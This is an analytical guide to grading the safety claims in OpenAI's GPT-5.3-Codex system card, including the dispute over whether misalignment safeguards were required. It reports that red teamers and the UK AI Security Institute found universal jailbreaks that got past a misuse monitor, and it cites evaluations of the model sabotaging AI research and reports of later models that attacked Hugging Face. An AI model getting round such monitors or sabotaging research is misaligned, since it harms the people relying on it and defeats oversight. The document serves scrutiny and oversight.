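- The model may have High capability in cybersecurity, which the framework defines as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations.
- It is the most capable model in cybersecurity that OpenAI has released.
- The protections against misuse reduce the risk enough.
- The model lacks long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction.
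- The framework therefore didn't require safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model itself acts against its developer's wishes.

The hospital would add a claim about its own use. OpenAI writes that the model works in a sandbox and, by default, has no network access and no permission to edit files outside its workspace. The card describes this design but reports no test of it, so the reviewer marks the claim unsupported. The hospital's staff can probably check it in an afternoon.

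### Tracing the first three claims

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In the card, OpenAI more cautiously writes that it has no definitive evidence of High capability but can't rule it out. The reviewer should grade the claim as worded in the card.

OpenAI based this decision on three tests, which required the model to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, find and exploit real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and carry out complete attacks on a simulated network (Cyber Range). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so the results support only the claim that the model may have it.

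The text doesn't give the pass marks, and one result may have been close to the mark. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. The earlier GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, which OpenAI judged not consistent enough for High. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. This uncertainty matters less than usual because OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

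The claim that this is OpenAI's most capable model in cybersecurity is only partly supported. On Cyber Range, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), against 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex. But Irregular, an outside security lab, got a different ranking:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
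| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking outperformed the new model on two sets and matched it on the third. Irregular apparently ran the older models with different software, which might explain the result. The reviewer could ask Irregular about this.

Checking the Cyber Range table turns up two more problems. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47%, or 7 out of 15, but the table shows that the model attempted only 11 scenarios and passed 64% of them. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve the Leaked Token scenario, but the table credits GPT-5.2-Codex. The totals match the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. Neither problem changes the High rating, but a reviewer who finds errors like these should check the remaining figures more carefully.

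The evidence on misuse is mixed. OpenAI added a monitor that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. In 1,375 hours, red teamers found six universal jailbreaks, about one per 229 hours, that beat the monitor on all six test requests. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort. However, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. This jailbreak used a single message and, with up to 200 tries per request, got forbidden answers to about 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

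In a second exercise, red teamers reported 279 dangerous exchanges that the monitor had let through, and experts confirmed 132 of them. Both exercises used earlier models with the monitor attached, although OpenAI doubts that the new model would change the results much. OpenAI also relies on identity checks and account bans, but the card has no test results for them. OpenAI left some details out of the public summary because they could help attackers. The reviewer can reasonably mark the claim as partly supported.

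### Missing tests

OpenAI used to report results on hacking puzzles at high school, college and professional level. In this card it reports only the professional ones, and it gives a good reason for dropping the easier levels, which is that models have become too capable for them to be useful.

It also left out 6 of the 40 CVE-Bench problems because of technical issues. The model scored 90% on the other 34. Its score on all 40 would have been about 77% if it had failed the six and about 92% if it had solved them. The reviewer should note this range and check whether the next card includes the six problems.

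### The dispute over the missing safeguards

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both sides for Fortune. The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It said that the model hadn't shown this in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that OpenAI's experts had confirmed the finding.

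According to the card, OpenAI treated the model as High. It monitored its staff's use of the model but reviewed the activity only afterwards, so the monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI admits that this wouldn't be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes, and that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy.

Whether the framework required more depends on its wording. In the risk column of the relevant table, OpenAI describes the danger of a model getting round the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the safeguards column, it requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

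OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so a safeguard might apply only when its risk is present. A separate table links long-range autonomy to a misalignment report for any model with a High rating. But the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that a misaligned model is safe. If the duty covered only models with long-range autonomy, that argument would rarely be useful. The text therefore seems to support the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively.

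*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from when the framework was new, is useful here because its author wrote before the dispute and so had no side to defend. It lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but adds "probably" and calls the role of autonomy unclear. Others were more certain after the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which defends the Midas Project's position, reports that thezvi and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

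Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI had time to fix it. OpenAI predicted in its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would reach the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future. It published its interpretation more than two months later, in the card for the first model to which the question applied. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had already criticised the framework as a whole in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

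### What only OpenAI can answer

Readers can't tell from the card whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI names one proxy test, TerminalBench, but doesn't give the model's score or the score that would have changed its conclusion. It also doesn't publish its experts' reasoning.

Some results in the card suggest more autonomy than OpenAI's conclusion implies. OpenAI writes that the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, and in Irregular's other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints.

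OpenAI's argument is weakest where it treats the two abilities differently. OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't reliably test for it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

Apollo Research's results add to this concern. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on sabotaging AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. Testers told the model to cause damage in these short tasks, so the results don't show that it would do so on its own.

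A developer also has a commercial reason to find that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that its earlier version created an "enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to that pressure, and nothing in the card shows that OpenAI did. But the pressure is a good reason for a reviewer to ask for the scores.

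The duty applies to "large-scale" internal deployment, but OpenAI also doesn't say how many of its staff used the model or what they used it for.

### Later incidents and the official response

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, the founder of the Midas Project argues that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were. That is a fair question about the later models, but their behavior doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

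In July, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that its existing evaluations had missed this. The proxy tests in February may have had a similar weakness.

Neither the California Attorney General nor a court appears to have announced a finding on the Midas Project's complaint. In February, the Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. It later subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

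The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to include the complaint. Neither Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewer should write "no official finding announced" and the date of the search next to the complaint, but shouldn't treat the lack of a finding as clearing OpenAI.

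### Why two people should grade

Grading involves judgement, so two reviewers should grade the claims separately before they compare grades. If the second reviewer sees the first one's grades, the two will probably agree more often than if they had worked independently.

Even independent reviewers agree some of the time by luck. Suppose they agree on 80% of claims, and their grading habits would produce 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

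(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

If two reviewers agree on 80% of claims and would agree on 50% by chance, they have achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.6. The same 80% means much less if each reviewer marks 90% of claims supported and 10% unsupported, because they would then agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa would be about −0.1, slightly worse than chance.

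Reviewers should calculate kappa over several cards, because a single card has too few claims for a useful value. With five claims, changing one grade moves the agreement by 20 percentage points. Even with 50 claims, a kappa of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A low kappa usually means that reviewers need clearer definitions of the grades.

When two reviewers grade a claim differently, each should show the other the passage behind the grade. Suppose one marks the claim about long-range autonomy unsupported because the card has no score for it, and the other marks it impossible to judge because OpenAI refers to tests it hasn't published. They agree on the facts and differ only on the definitions. Under the definitions above, the claim is impossible to judge, and they can add a note that some published results count against it.

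If two reviewers still disagree after rereading the passages, a third person can decide. Until then, the lower grade should stand, since a mistaken "supported" is likely to do more harm than an unnecessary question to the developer. The reviewers shouldn't average their grades, because "partly supported" would hide that one of them found no evidence.

### What to put in the governance file

For the release claims, the reviewers' record might look like this:

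| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have High cyber capability | Supported | It passed all three of OpenAI's tests |
| It is OpenAI's most capable model in cybersecurity | Partly supported | Cyber Range and Irregular's tests rank the models differently |
| Protections against misuse are sufficient | Partly supported | The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours |
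| The model lacks long-range autonomy | Impossible to judge | OpenAI hasn't published its proxy scores or its experts' reasoning |
| The framework didn't require misalignment safeguards | Partly supported | The wording allows two readings |

The file should also contain the saved documents, both reviewers' original grades, the reasons for any change, and the name of the person who made the final decision. It needs a date for the next review, and a rule that moves that date forward if there is a new model version or a serious incident.

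The hospital should send its questions in writing and keep them in the file with the replies. For this card, it could ask OpenAI:

- Which proxy tests did you use for long-range autonomy, what did the released model score, and what score would have changed your conclusion?
- How many of your staff used the model before release, and did you count this as large-scale deployment?
- When did you decide that the safeguards depended on autonomy, and did anyone on your Safety Advisory Group disagree?
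- Have you fixed the UK institute's jailbreak, and has anyone retested the released model?

If OpenAI doesn't answer a question, the question still belongs in the file, with the date the hospital sent it and what the hospital decided to do without the answer.

Even with the grades, the hospital has to make that decision itself. A team that uses the model in a sealed-off copy of its software might accept the gap on autonomy. If the model could reach patient records and the internet, the hospital would have a stronger reason to wait for an answer.

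### Why outsiders should read cards

The Midas Project built most of its case from two public documents within five days of the release. Reading public documents takes little work compared with testing a model, and it doesn't require the developer's permission. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, whether an assumption is realistic, and whether something else could explain a result. The people who created a test can often say whether the developer has interpreted it correctly.

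Reading a card this critically can also help the developer. Its staff may believe a weak argument, especially if everyone who reviewed it wanted to release the model. If they expect outsiders to find the weak points, they have a reason to spend more time on the card. Public criticism also gives employees who want better tests something to show their managers.

One drawback, as with Simula's review of Anthropic, is that criticism falls mainly on companies that disclose information. OpenAI itself supplied the two most damaging facts in this dispute. Critics can reduce this problem by crediting companies for their admissions and asking the same questions of competitors that have published less.

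Outside readers also can't force a decision. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. She contrasts this with accounting, where companies don't write the standards that auditors hold them to.

The most important limit is that a reader can find weak reasoning but not evidence the developer did not disclose. OpenAI's proxy tests may have shown clearly that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, or the scores may have been borderline. OpenAI could have published the same card in either case, and even a careful reader could not tell which was true.
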